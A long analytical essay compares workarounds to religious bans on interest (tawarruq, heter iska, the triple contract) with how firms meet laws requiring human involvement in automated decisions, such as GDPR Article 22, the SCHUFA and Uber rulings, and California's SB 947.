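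Everyone can also follow a clear rule about form. A shopkeeper can more easily learn that he must own goods before he sells them than work out whether a particular sale serves God's purpose in forbidding riba, because scholars have proposed several purposes. Al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi, argued that all transactions resemble hiyal to some degree, so people who detest hiyal really detest the rules of the law. The precedent of the dates supports him, since nobody who followed Muhammad's advice wanted the silver for its own sake.

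Formalists can also cite Qur'an 2:275 to argue that the legal category is what matters. The legal scholar Haider Ala Hamoudi mocks Islamic financial products by comparing them to halal hot dogs, which are made from chicken but designed to look as much like pork as possible. Jadalhaq and Russi (2020), in *Finding Direction at the Edge of Law and Life*, call the comparison unflattering, but it also helps the formalists. A chicken hot dog contains no pork, so a Muslim who eats one has fully obeyed the rule. The comparison works as a criticism only if riba is less like pork, an ingredient that can be replaced, and more like drunkenness, which changing the recipe of an alcoholic drink does not prevent.

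Critics reply that a judge's ignorance of intent limits only what the judge can do. The believer knows his own intent, which is why al-Shafi'i's followers could call a contract valid but sinful. Critics add that a bank's sharia board knows more than a judge does, because it reviews the whole sequence of contracts in advance, and the bank may openly sell the product as a source of cash.

A clear form is also easy for everyone to exploit. The Talmud's restriction of some devices to scholars reflects this worry, as does Isserlin's fear of making a mockery of the Torah. A rule that only experts may use would avoid the problem, but formalists could then no longer claim that ordinary people can follow the law without an expert.

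Al-Shatibi accepted that people should perform acts of worship as commanded, without looking for reasons. He thought the rules on dealings between people were different, because jurists could discover the interests those rules protect. This distinction leaves the formalist case fairly strong for the Sabbath but weakens it for loans, where the rule may protect the borrower's interests.

Hamoudi wants jurists to ask directly what a financial product should do in the economy. Jadalhaq and Russi reject the choice between form and function. They point to takaful, a form of insurance in which members pool their risks instead of transferring them to an insurer. It began as an attempt to find an Islamic equivalent of ordinary insurance. Later jurists developed a version based on the waqf, or charitable endowment, to make it comply in a less strained way. Jadalhaq and Russi think this version is also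 a persuasive account of how insurance could work in a Muslim society. The example shows that criticizing a product's form can improve the product. However, insurance has a useful function that jurists can redesign, while the metal trades in a tawarruq add little except cost.

### Lubetsky's prediction

Lubetsky tries to explain why some legal systems tolerate interest-avoiding fictions more than others. He classifies Islamic law, Talmudic law, Western law and the accounting standards known as GAAP by how formally experts interpret the rules and whether the system has an "ordering vocation". This term presumably means that the system's task is to give people settled arrangements for their dealings. He argues that only Islamic law combines formal interpretation with this vocation, so it should be the most tolerant.

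The contrast between Islamic law and the Talmud on credit sales fits the prediction well. In thirteenth-century England, someone accused Milo of Evesham of usury for selling grain for more than its value that day. Roman jurists also opposed legal loopholes, which they called *fraus legis* (fraud on the law). Sadique is therefore mistaken to suggest that man-made law has little reason to worry about such devices.

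Lubetsky's dimensions fit other evidence less well. The rabbis later relaxed their own rule on credit sales, and Israeli banks rely on the heter iska. According to ISD, which distributes Hillel Gamoran's history of the Jewish ban, the book describes how Jewish law relaxed the ban over the centuries because it harmed the community's economic welfare. The dimensions would have to change over time to explain this. They also cannot easily explain why Hanafis and Malikis, working within the same tradition, disagreed about 'inah, or why two modern academies banned organised tawarruq.

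Politics may matter as much as legal style. Rubin (2011) argues in *Institutions, the Rise of Commerce, and the Persistence of Laws* that early Islamic rulers depended more on religious authorities for their legitimacy than European rulers did. In Europe, the growth of commerce helped loosen the restrictions on interest. Where a ban survives, merchants have more reason to look for devices and jurists have more occasion to approve them. Islamic law might therefore seem unusually tolerant of legal fictions partly because other systems no longer needed them. However, Rubin's theory is about why bans last, and it does not directly explain the Jewish case, in which the ban survived for centuries without a Jewish state.

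### One tawarruq, judged by each test

Suppose a father needs money for his daughter's operation and uses the organised tawarruq described earlier. He receives 19,900 now and owes 21,000 in a year. The bank really owns the metal before selling it to him, neither sale formally requires the other, and he has the right to take delivery of the metal instead of letting the bank resell it for him.

| Test | Deciding fact | Result |
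|---|---|---|
| Outward form | Each sale is complete and separate | Valid |
| Intention | Both sides want an exchange of money now for more money later | Sinful but valid for a Shafi'i; void for a jurist who judges contracts by intent |
| Purpose | The metal serves only to produce the debt | Void on al-Shatibi's reasoning |
| Working terms | He could take delivery of the metal | Passes |
| Need | The operation is urgent | Passes |
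| Hardship or exploitation | The money pays for the operation but costs 105 more than a 5 percent loan | Disputed |

If he wanted the money for a holiday rather than the operation, only the last two results would change. If the broker would never deliver so small a quantity of metal, the transaction would be a sham under the working-terms test, no matter how urgent the operation was.

Whether the contract passes on intention depends on whose intention matters. The academies allowed classical tawarruq, in which the customer doesn't want the goods either. They would still prohibit this contract, despite the father's need and his right to the metal, because of his understanding with the bank. AAOIFI would accept his need but would normally want him to sell the metal without the bank's help.

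The purpose test is also less certain than the table suggests, because its result depends on why God forbade riba. If the reason was to stop debts from growing when people cannot pay, the father's fixed debt is acceptable until he has to refinance it with another tawarruq. If the reason was to prevent any charge for the use of money, the contract was wrong from the start. Under Syed and Omar's framework, his need could not outweigh that failure, because a device has to meet all five criteria.

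## Who approves the devices, and what becomes of the prohibition

Few people who sign a tawarruq or a heter iska apply these tests themselves. They rely on a scholar who has approved the contract, and at an Islamic bank that scholar usually works for the bank.

### Scholars who work for the bank

An Islamic bank appoints a sharia board, whose members answer its questions with legal opinions called fatwas. According to *Fatwas and the Fate of Islamic Finance* (Hegazy, 2005), the board also helps write the bank's standard contracts, audits its transactions and tells shareholders each year whether the bank has obeyed Islamic law. Board members therefore audit contracts they helped design. After the Enron scandal, American law barred accountants from auditing companies they also advised. Hegazy found that nobody had proposed a similar rule for sharia boards, although he thinks they need one more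 than accountants do. Accountants apply rules that somebody else wrote, whereas a sharia board also decides what the rules mean.

Most board members receive a fixed salary, which shareholders set on the directors' recommendation. The bylaws of Faisal Islamic Bank of Egypt instead gave board members 5 to 10 percent of the bank's net profit. Many medieval jurists would have objected to either arrangement. They let a person who asked for a fatwa pay for the paper and ink but not for the opinion, because payment might influence the answer. Some thought a jurist could draw a stipend, but only from the public treasury.

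Rabbis once had a similar rule. *Sacred Profit* (Calder 2014), a doctoral dissertation in sociology, reports that scholars in Talmudic times could not charge for their knowledge of the law and worked as tanners, carpenters and water-carriers. Later jurists found ways to reward them without breaking the rule, such as tax exemptions and the right to set up in the market before anyone else. By the twelfth century most rabbis accepted fees, though Maimonides, who codified Jewish law, denounced the practice.

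A bank also influences its scholars by choosing which question to ask, how to word it and whom to ask. It can read a scholar's earlier opinions before appointing him. Islamic law presumes that an act is permissible unless there is evidence against it, so a scholar can approve a product by finding weaknesses in the case for banning it. He doesn't have to consider whether the product is good for the economy, because the bank hasn't asked him that.

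Hegazy's history of murabaha shows how asking a second question can remove limits set by the first answer. In the mid-1970s the jurist Faraj al-Sanhuri approved Sami Humud's proposal for murabaha finance, but the customer could still change his mind after the bank had bought the goods. Banks therefore asked whether his promise to buy could be binding. Most jurists had long held that such promises do not bind, but scholars on the banks' boards searched the legal literature and found an early jurist, Ibn Shubruma, whose opinion supported the banks. A conference on Islamic banking in Dubai adopted his opinion in 1978.

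One critic complained that the scholars in Dubai had not had time to consult their books. Abdul Sattar Abu Ghudda, who had approved the binding promise, later advised against it, but many banks kept it. By 2005, Hegazy says, murabaha made up over 70 percent of Islamic banks' transactions.

Hegazy shows that scholars have a motive to approve products, as did El-Gamal, who wrote that they earn fees from the prohibition. But Hegazy doesn't show that payment changed any particular ruling. Scholars also have a motive to refuse some products, since their approval would soon lose its value if they gave it to everyone.

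Calder found evidence of this in interviews with 303 people in 20 countries for his later book, *The Paradox of Islamic Finance* (2024). *From Piety to Profit* (Apaydin, 2024), a review of the book, reports that scholars defended their high fees by comparing themselves to auditors and lawyers. They occasionally rejected products, which delayed banks and cost them money. Usmani's attack on sukuk in 2007 shocked the industry but strengthened his authority. In his dissertation, Calder mentions a commodities exchange in Dubai that had to build a complicated trading structure to satisfy one scholar, Hussein Hamid Hassan.

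A few scholars sit on many boards. Calder cites a 2011 survey of most of the world's sharia boards in which the leading scholars held a very large share of the seats. If this is still true, it could make these scholars more independent, because a scholar with many clients depends less on any one of them. It also means a bank needs only a few approvals for the whole industry to accept a product. Some of the same people help write the industry's standards, so Hegazy wanted AAOIFI's scholars to hold no positions at banks.

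### Standards, bank documents and Sabbath machines

Where a regulator enforces AAOIFI's standards, a bank can't avoid them by choosing a lenient board. According to LHR Times, AAOIFI says about 50 regulators in more than 40 countries have adopted or recognised its standards. Adoption is often partial, however. Pakistan's central bank has adopted 20 standards so far, not including the one on tawarruq.

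Some countries, including Malaysia, Sudan and Indonesia, have national sharia boards with power over banks. A national board takes the choice of scholar away from the bank, but it may be no stricter than the bank's own board. Malaysia permits organised tawarruq, although two international academies forbid it.

Rabbinic supervision of banks is much lighter, because one document can cover everything a bank does. In 1922 Ezriel Eiger, the grand rabbi of Lublin, published a study of this "general" heter iska. Some rabbis objected that an investment needs the active consent of both parties. They came to accept it for institutions, reasoning that anyone who does business with a bank agrees to its terms. Some Israeli banks display the document on the wall with a rabbi's authorisation. Calder also mentions a bank in Lakewood, New Jersey, that wrote a heter iska into its charter in 2011, then the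 only American bank to have done so.

A rabbi can approve such a document without looking at any of the loans it covers. Wolf gives the example of a customer who borrows from a bank to buy that bank's shares. The bank knows how the shares have performed, so it has no reason to demand proof of his profit, or a fixed payment in place of the proof. Yet the general document covers his loan like any other. A board that reviewed each product would be more likely to catch this problem.

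The organisations that certify Sabbath machines, such as Zomet and Halperin's institute, often design them too. A designer understands the circuit well enough to apply the law to it, but may also want the product to succeed. Even so, both institutes put limits on their indirect-causation devices, which kept the devices out of the mass market that the KosherSwitch's promoters wanted.

### Why the industry grew in Islam

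Judaism, Christianity and Islam all banned interest, and their jurists devised similar ways round the ban, so the devices alone can't explain why only Islam has a large industry based on them. Calder attributes the difference to the jurists, arguing that a detailed religious ban on interest appears when they become a profession, lasts as long as they keep their standing, and disappears when they lose it. He dates the beginning to the Mishnah in Judaism, to the eighth and ninth centuries in Islam, and in Western Christianity to the *Decretum*, a systematic collection of church law that the monk Gratian completed around 1140.

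On this theory, jurists preserve a ban by adapting it to what merchants need. Calder illustrates this with the Jewish law on lending grain, drawing on Gamoran's *Jewish Law in Transition* (2008). The early rabbis banned lending a bushel for a bushel, but made an exception for a borrower who already owned as much grain and couldn't get at it, for instance because he had lost the key to his storehouse. In the third century Rabbi Isaac ruled that a borrower with a little grain could borrow a great deal. In the eighth century Ahai Gaon allowed people who owned no grain to borrow it, as long as it was on sale at a known price. In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo, who wrote the *Shulchan Arukh*, allowed loans even when nobody knew the price, if the lender first gave the borrower a small amount of grain. After that almost anyone could borrow grain, although no rabbi had repealed the ban.

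Gamoran finds similar changes in the rules on advance payment, credit sales, mortgages and investments, and calls the overall result the collapse of the biblical law. Calder looks at the same rulings and emphasises that the rabbis never stopped calling interest a grave sin. Maimonides accepted the exception for grain with a known price, and also wrote that a lender who takes interest eats his neighbour's flesh.

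Today the Jewish ban on interest matters mainly to Orthodox Jews, since Reform and Conservative congregations almost entirely ignore it. Orthodox jurists have kept their authority, but no separate Jewish banking industry has developed. The general heter iska probably explains this better than the jurists' continued authority does. A bank can sign this one document and keep selling its ordinary products, so observant Jews don't need special loans.

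Muslim jurists lost much of their power under colonial rule and secular governments, but they survived as teachers, preachers and judges of family law. In the 1970s oil money gave them new work. Dubai Islamic Bank, the first for-profit Islamic bank, opened in 1975, and the new banks in the Gulf asked jurists to certify their products. The pioneers of Islamic economics had wanted banks to share profits and losses with their customers. But the banks had to compete with conventional ones, and Gulf regulators thought trading in goods would put depositors' money at too much risk, so the banks turned to murabaha instead.

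Because Islamic banks certify individual products, each new product creates work for jurists, lawyers and auditors. Calder put the industry's assets at $1.6 trillion in 2014, and Simpson and Ahlesaadat (2026) put them at almost $6 trillion. Calder's theory about jurists explains why the ban still existed for an industry to develop around it. The industry's size is due more to oil and the growth of financial markets, both of which Apaydin's review also emphasises.

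### How the Christian ban ended

The Christian ban grew stricter as trade revived. Church councils in 1139, 1179 and 1215 ordered excommunication for usurers and denied them Christian burial, and in 1234 Pope Gregory IX told princes to expel them. Yet the jurists who worked out the details of the ban also made exceptions. A lender could claim compensation for a loss the loan had caused him, a profit he had given up, or late repayment. The jurists called this compensation "interest" to distinguish it from usury.

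The triple contract came much closer to an ordinary loan. Rubin defines it as a partnership, insurance on the investor's capital, and the sale of an uncertain profit for a smaller certain one. Suppose an investor puts 100 ducats into a merchant's venture and expects a profit of 12. He gives up 4 of that profit in return for a guarantee of his 100, and sells his claim to the other 8 for a fixed payment of 5. He will receive 105 whatever happens to the venture. Each contract was lawful by itself, but together they amounted to a loan at 5 percent. Organised tawarruq works much like this, since a jurist who looks at each sale separately may find nothing wrong.

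Many secular rulers had allowed moderate interest since the thirteenth century. By the end of the fifteenth, church authorities also permitted the triple contract, but the formal ban on interest lasted much longer. Rome declared moderate interest legal for everyone in a series of decisions between 1822 and 1836, and in 1917 a new code of church law allowed it.

Protestants gave up the ban sooner. Luther wanted to keep it without the legalism, but it died out among his followers within about a century. Calvin allowed limited interest from the start. Calder regards both outcomes as evidence that a ban cannot survive without jurists. However, merchants and rulers who wanted credit also had reasons to weaken the church's jurists, so the jurists and the ban may have declined for the same reason.

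### Rubin's model

Rubin puts more emphasis on rulers than on jurists. In his model, a ruler and a religious authority each decide how freely to allow interest. The ruler wants the law that suits the economy, because it gives him more to tax, but he loses legitimacy if he departs from the authority's ruling. The authority wants to stay close to its original doctrine, because its power rests on guarding eternal truths, but it loses influence if its ruling strays too far from the ruler's law. When trade expands, the ruler relaxes the law, and the authority partly follows him.

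These choices affect a second period, which may be generations later. The ruler then depends less on religious approval if the religious authority has revised its doctrine or if the two have openly disagreed. Rubin assumes that neither player considers this effect.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let 0 stand for a complete ban on charging interest and 100 for complete freedom to charge it. The original doctrine is 0, and new trade makes 100 the best rule for the economy. The ruler chooses *p* to minimise (*p* − 100)² + *d*(*p* − *c*)², where *d* is his dependence on religious approval. The religious authority chooses *c* to minimise (*c* − *p*)² + *c*². The solution is *p* = 100/(1 + *d*/2) and *c* = *p*/2. Suppose also that *d* falls by 0.01 for each point *c* has moved from 0, and by another 0.01 for each point between *p* and *c*.

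| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence at the start | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Ruler's rule, first period | 67 | 33 |
| Religious rule, first period | 33 | 17 |
| Dependence in the second period | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Ruler's rule, second period | 86 | 35 |
| Religious rule, second period | 43 | 18 |

When the ruler depends little on religious approval, the ruler and the religious authority disagree openly, the ruler comes to need that approval even less, and the ban continues to weaken. When the ruler depends on it heavily, their positions stay close and almost nothing changes.

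Rubin traces the greater dependence of Muslim rulers to how the two religions began. Early Christians lived under Roman law and had no state of their own, whereas Islam and its first state grew up together. He treats this difference as a historical accident, not a result of either religion's teaching.

Rubin tests the model against the timing of events. The European church kept its ban for centuries after trade revived, and relaxed it in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, after it had lost much of its power over kings. In his view, dislike of change alone would not explain this timing. He also uses the model to explain why Islam was at first the more lenient religion. Muslim traders needed credit earlier, and jurists met the need by approving devices such as the double sale. Because these devices required little change to doctrine, they did not set rulers against jurists, so nothing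 weakened the jurists' authority or the ban.

Rubin argues that the Ottoman sultans faced fewer threats than earlier rulers and so needed less religious support. The rules on interest became looser, as the model predicts. Ebu's-su'ud, a leading sixteenth-century jurist, permitted moderate interest under the name of a "transaction", though charging more than 15 percent was a crime. Seventeenth-century court records from the Anatolian city of Kayseri show that 20 percent was considered acceptable. Nearly all the loans with interest in those records still involved a ruse, such as the borrower's supposed sale of a building to the lender, but Rubin doubts that most lenders really carried out the ruse.

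Calder objects that Rubin gives no way to measure how much a ruler depends on religious approval, which makes the central claim very hard to test. He also disputes that the ban restricted Muslims more than Christians. Muslim merchants regularly evaded or ignored it, and Calder knows of virtually no case in which a Muslim court prosecuted someone for usury. From 1207, church judges in Europe could prosecute a person who merely had a reputation as a usurer. This second objection is about how well the ban worked, so Rubin could accept it and still be right about why the ban formally lasted.

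### Does a workaround preserve a rule or empty it?

If Rubin is right about the double sale, workarounds can preserve the wording of a rule by reducing the pressure to repeal it. A merchant who can already borrow has little reason to demand that jurists legalise interest. Defenders and critics of the devices could both accept this, but they disagree about whether a rule that survives this way still does any good.

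In *The Paradox of Islamic Finance*, Calder agrees with critics that the most popular Islamic products behave like loans at interest, but he finds that the workarounds have deep meaning for the scholars and for the hundreds of millions of Muslims who respect them. Defenders can also argue that the workarounds keep the prohibition alive until people want to take it more seriously. In colonial Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, villagers used customary credit contracts that avoided open interest. Calder thinks these contracts helped preserve the belief that plain interest was un-Islamic, which the new banks of the 1970s could then build on.

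Jurists have sometimes rejected a device because it would leave nothing of the rule. A medieval French Talmudist, the Ri of Orleans, suggested that a lender could charge a penalty whenever the borrower missed a repayment date, since a penalty for breaking the agreement would not count as interest. The *Mordechai*, another medieval work, objected that this would wipe out the prohibition, and the *Shulchan Arukh* forbade penalties that grow each week. Wolf thinks the modern heter iska has had much the same effect. He writes that people now behave "as if there were no such thing as a prohibition of ribbit", and he finds no earlier allowance of similar scope.

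He also describes an American case in which a heter iska set payments above the legal limit on interest. The judge accepted that the contract was a business arrangement, not a loan, so the usury laws did not apply. This result may be unusual, since the New York judges in *Kirzner* and *Junik* treated the money as an ordinary loan. But the ruling left a Jewish borrower with less protection than American law gives other borrowers, and Wolf calls the story shocking.

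Israel Meir Kagan, a revered rabbi known as the Chofetz Chaim, preferred interest-free loans even to a valid heter iska. Bais HaVaad's *Ribbis and the Heter Iska* gives his two reasons. First, many people don't fully understand the contract, and signing it is not enough to make it work. Second, a lender who charges for his money gives up the chance to fulfill the commandment to lend freely and reduces kindness in the world. Bais HaVaad adds that most authorities permit a properly executed heter iska without reservation.

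Better teaching could address the first of Kagan's reasons but not the second. Jewish law forbids interest and also commands people to lend to those in need, and even a perfectly drafted heter iska satisfies only the prohibition. Wolf considers the duty to lend without interest even more important in today's economy. But he doubts free-loan societies could replace the banks, since Israeli mortgages alone amount to tens of billions of shekels. He concludes that banning interest is unrealistic today and that the question is which allowance is most reasonable.

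The case against the devices is strongest for small loans between people who know each other, because someone who might have lent to a neighbour for nothing can now charge him with a clear conscience. For a mortgage, the likely alternative to a heter iska is no loan at all, or one that openly breaks religious law. Christian history suggests that workarounds are not enough to preserve a rule, because the church accepted the triple contract but eventually gave up its ban on interest.

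### Pakistan's deadline

Pakistan will soon have to decide what counts as ending riba. According to LHR Times, the 26th Amendment to its constitution requires the country to eliminate riba before 1 January 2028, following an April 2022 judgment of the Federal Shariat Court. Islamic banks hold 28 percent of the country's deposits and 38 percent of its financing, so most of the banking system has yet to change.

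If ending riba means only ending loans at interest, Pakistan could comply by moving customers to murabaha and other approved contracts. Borrowers might pay about as much as before. The government could replace its bonds with lease-based sukuk, which the central bank allows issuers to buy back at face value. Investors would then have much the same claim on the state as they do now, unless Pakistan adopted a stricter rule such as AAOIFI's draft Standard 62. These changes would not be enough if riba includes any guaranteed charge for the use of money, because banks would then have to share their customers' losses.

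Pakistan has tried something closer to that. Under Zia-ul-Haq, its military ruler from 1977 to 1988, the government set out to base the whole financial sector on sharing profits and losses. Apaydin reports that the arrangements did not work as intended and that a major crisis followed. The government eventually went back to the Gulf's model, in which scholars certify products one by one. But the Pakistani public, she writes, still tends to judge Islamic finance by whether the whole system promotes welfare, while Saudis tend to ask whether each transaction is valid. Many Pakistanis may therefore not accept that new contracts have ended riba, even if every scholar on the banks' boards approves them.

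Even under the narrower definition, Pakistan will probably miss the December 2027 deadline for part of its public debt. The government plans to let any remaining conventional debt mature before replacing it, so it will presumably still owe interest on some of that debt.

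## Laws that require a human to decide

People can also satisfy some secular prohibitions through a formal step. For example, several governments forbid organisations to leave certain decisions about people entirely to software. An organisation can often comply through human sign-off, in which a person formally approves a decision that an AI system has proposed.

Demand for such rules comes largely from people who lost something important and could find no person who had made the decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers had complained. Uber's software shut drivers' accounts without human involvement when it flagged possible fraud or their ratings fell below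 a threshold, and their income stopped at once. Uber had not properly told drivers that a machine made these decisions, which made the decisions hard to contest. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a "computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are major.

Uber disputes part of this. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, it denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. Uber also told reporters that it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022 and that people now review suspensions, according to *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (Nairametrics, 2026). Whether such a review satisfies the law depends on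 what the reviewer has to do.

### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody objects.

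There are three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A firm can therefore involve a person before the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated, or let the software decide under an exception and provide a person afterwards for anyone who objects. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public bodies, describes both roles for human reviewers. Involving a person beforehand also frees the firm from the special duties attached to automated decisions, such as explaining the system's logic, so the firm has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer never changes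 anything.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. Firms could then use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), published in October, still describes Article 22 as a restriction on automated decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about design. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness or help employers hire and dismiss people. The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.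 A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result, except in some biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. A bank could satisfy much of the article with a well-designed screen and a trained officer who seldom intervenes. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

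### The British rules

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when the relevant section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

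Failing the test now matters much less than under the old rule. The main remaining prohibition covers decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, with some exceptions. A firm may automate most other significant decisions as long as it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removed people's right to meaningful human involvement in most significant decisions.

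The Act lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that human involvement in particular kinds of case is or is not meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out token reviews, or to count a brief glance as meaningful whatever it contributed to the decision.

Britain's intelligence services have a far easier test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently pass this test if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never opened the file.

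### The American rules

American states have mostly legislated one sector at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, divides their laws and bills into four groups:

- Simple review laws require only that a person take some part. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions.
- Worker-in-command bills let workers reject or override the system. An early version of one California bill would also have banned performance measures that press workers to accept its recommendations.
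- Other bills give more weight to the worker's own evaluation. A Washington bill would stop schools from disciplining students on the basis of algorithmic predictions without an independent human investigation.
- The strictest reserve certain tasks for people, such as nursing assessments and triage in an Illinois bill.

Some bills in the simple review group exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if anyone has reviewed the document. Khan warns that even a cursory review could then be enough to avoid disclosure.

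The states also treat health-insurance denials differently. According to Khan, a 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, while a 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms in denying benefits. A Washington insurer can therefore keep its algorithm if it has enough doctors to review the denials, but a Texas insurer needs people to make those decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California's AB 1979 prevents AI from replacing a licensed professional's judgment in hospitals and clinics.

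California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision, and it must name a human contact.

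The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. An earlier draft required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. The final text does not require a manager to support the decision with other evidence, although PYMNTS reports that it does.

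An example in the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* shows why the change matters. A system examines timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens her personnel file learns that she is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the result. If he checks only the timecards, he will find that the system counted her absences correctly and may think he has corroborated the decision, although firing her for the leave could still break other laws.

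The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". However, once somebody shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 126 unlawful dismissals would cost $63,000. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, legislators removed protections for gig workers, so the law may not help drivers like those who complained about Uber.

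### When a human does not count

The CJEU's case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving a poor assessment of her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the assessment. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

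The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA therefore could not avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a bank. The EU court saw a risk of "circumventing" Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

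Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The judges did not say how often a bank must follow the score before the score counts as the decision. They also did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application. The ruling could apply to a conscientious reviewer as well as a careless one, because a person who thoroughly checks an accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time.

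Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam appeal court had ruled on Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its risk staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found from Uber's evidence that the review was little more than a symbolic act, so the decisions were solely automated. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied Article 22 to automated processing that affected drivers' work and pay, and ordered Ola to explain more of that processing. After the Uber ruling, a company that relies on human review should be ready to prove what its reviewers did.

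Regulators use similar tests. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned firms not to fabricate human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO wants reviewers to have real authority, understand the system's output and be able to override it, and does not accept rubber-stamping.

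The ICO also talked to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Keystone Law (2026), it concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. A statutory code that courts must take into account is not due to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

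### A loan officer who approves in batches

Suppose a bank's own model proposes rejecting 200 loan applicants a day. An officer scrolls through the list for 20 minutes, or six seconds per applicant, and approves all the rejections with one click. She is free to overrule the model, but her refusal rate, the share of its proposals she rejects or changes, is one in a thousand.

At another bank, officers spend ten minutes on each file, ask applicants for missing documents and overrule the model in one case in a hundred. At 200 files a day, this takes 33 hours, or more than four full-time officers. The table applies the main tests to both banks. For comparison, it treats the intelligence services' test as if it covered banks and SB 947 as if it covered loans.

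| Test | Deciding question | Batch approval | Ten-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Did any person take part? | Not solely automated | Not solely automated |
| SCHUFA | How strongly does the result depend on the score? | Solely automated | Possibly solely automated |
| Amsterdam appeal court | Did the reviewer contribute anything real? | Solely automated | Not solely automated |
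| ICO draft guidance | Did the reviewer have authority and understanding, and exercise judgment? | Solely automated | Not solely automated |
| British intelligence services | Could somebody have intervened? | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Do the design and staffing make effective oversight possible? | Doubtful | Probably satisfied |
| SB 947 | Did a person corroborate the output? | Breach | Satisfied |

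It is uncertain how SCHUFA applies to these banks because each runs its own model. The court was concerned that the agency knew how it had calculated the score but the bank did not. A bank that owns the model can explain it, so a later court might give more weight to what the officer does. If the officer's approval doesn't count as a human decision, the first bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. It would probably argue that automated refusals are necessary for entering into loan contracts, but that argument is hard to defend when another bank manages with human reviewers.

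In Britain, the first bank could generally keep its batches if it used no especially sensitive data, treated the refusals as automated and provided the safeguards. Applicants might be better off than if the bank claimed an officer had considered their cases, because they would learn that the decision was automated and that they could ask for a person.

### Errors, responsibility and dignity

Supporters of these laws have several aims, and a formal approval can serve one of them while failing another. The most practical aim is accuracy. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who introduced SB 947, said that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", and the GDPR's preamble also mentions errors and discrimination. The officer who approves batches hardly reduces these risks, since she has no time to notice a mistake. A bank could reduce them without human sign-off by testing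 its model and correcting the data, and if accuracy were the only aim, the law could require those steps instead.

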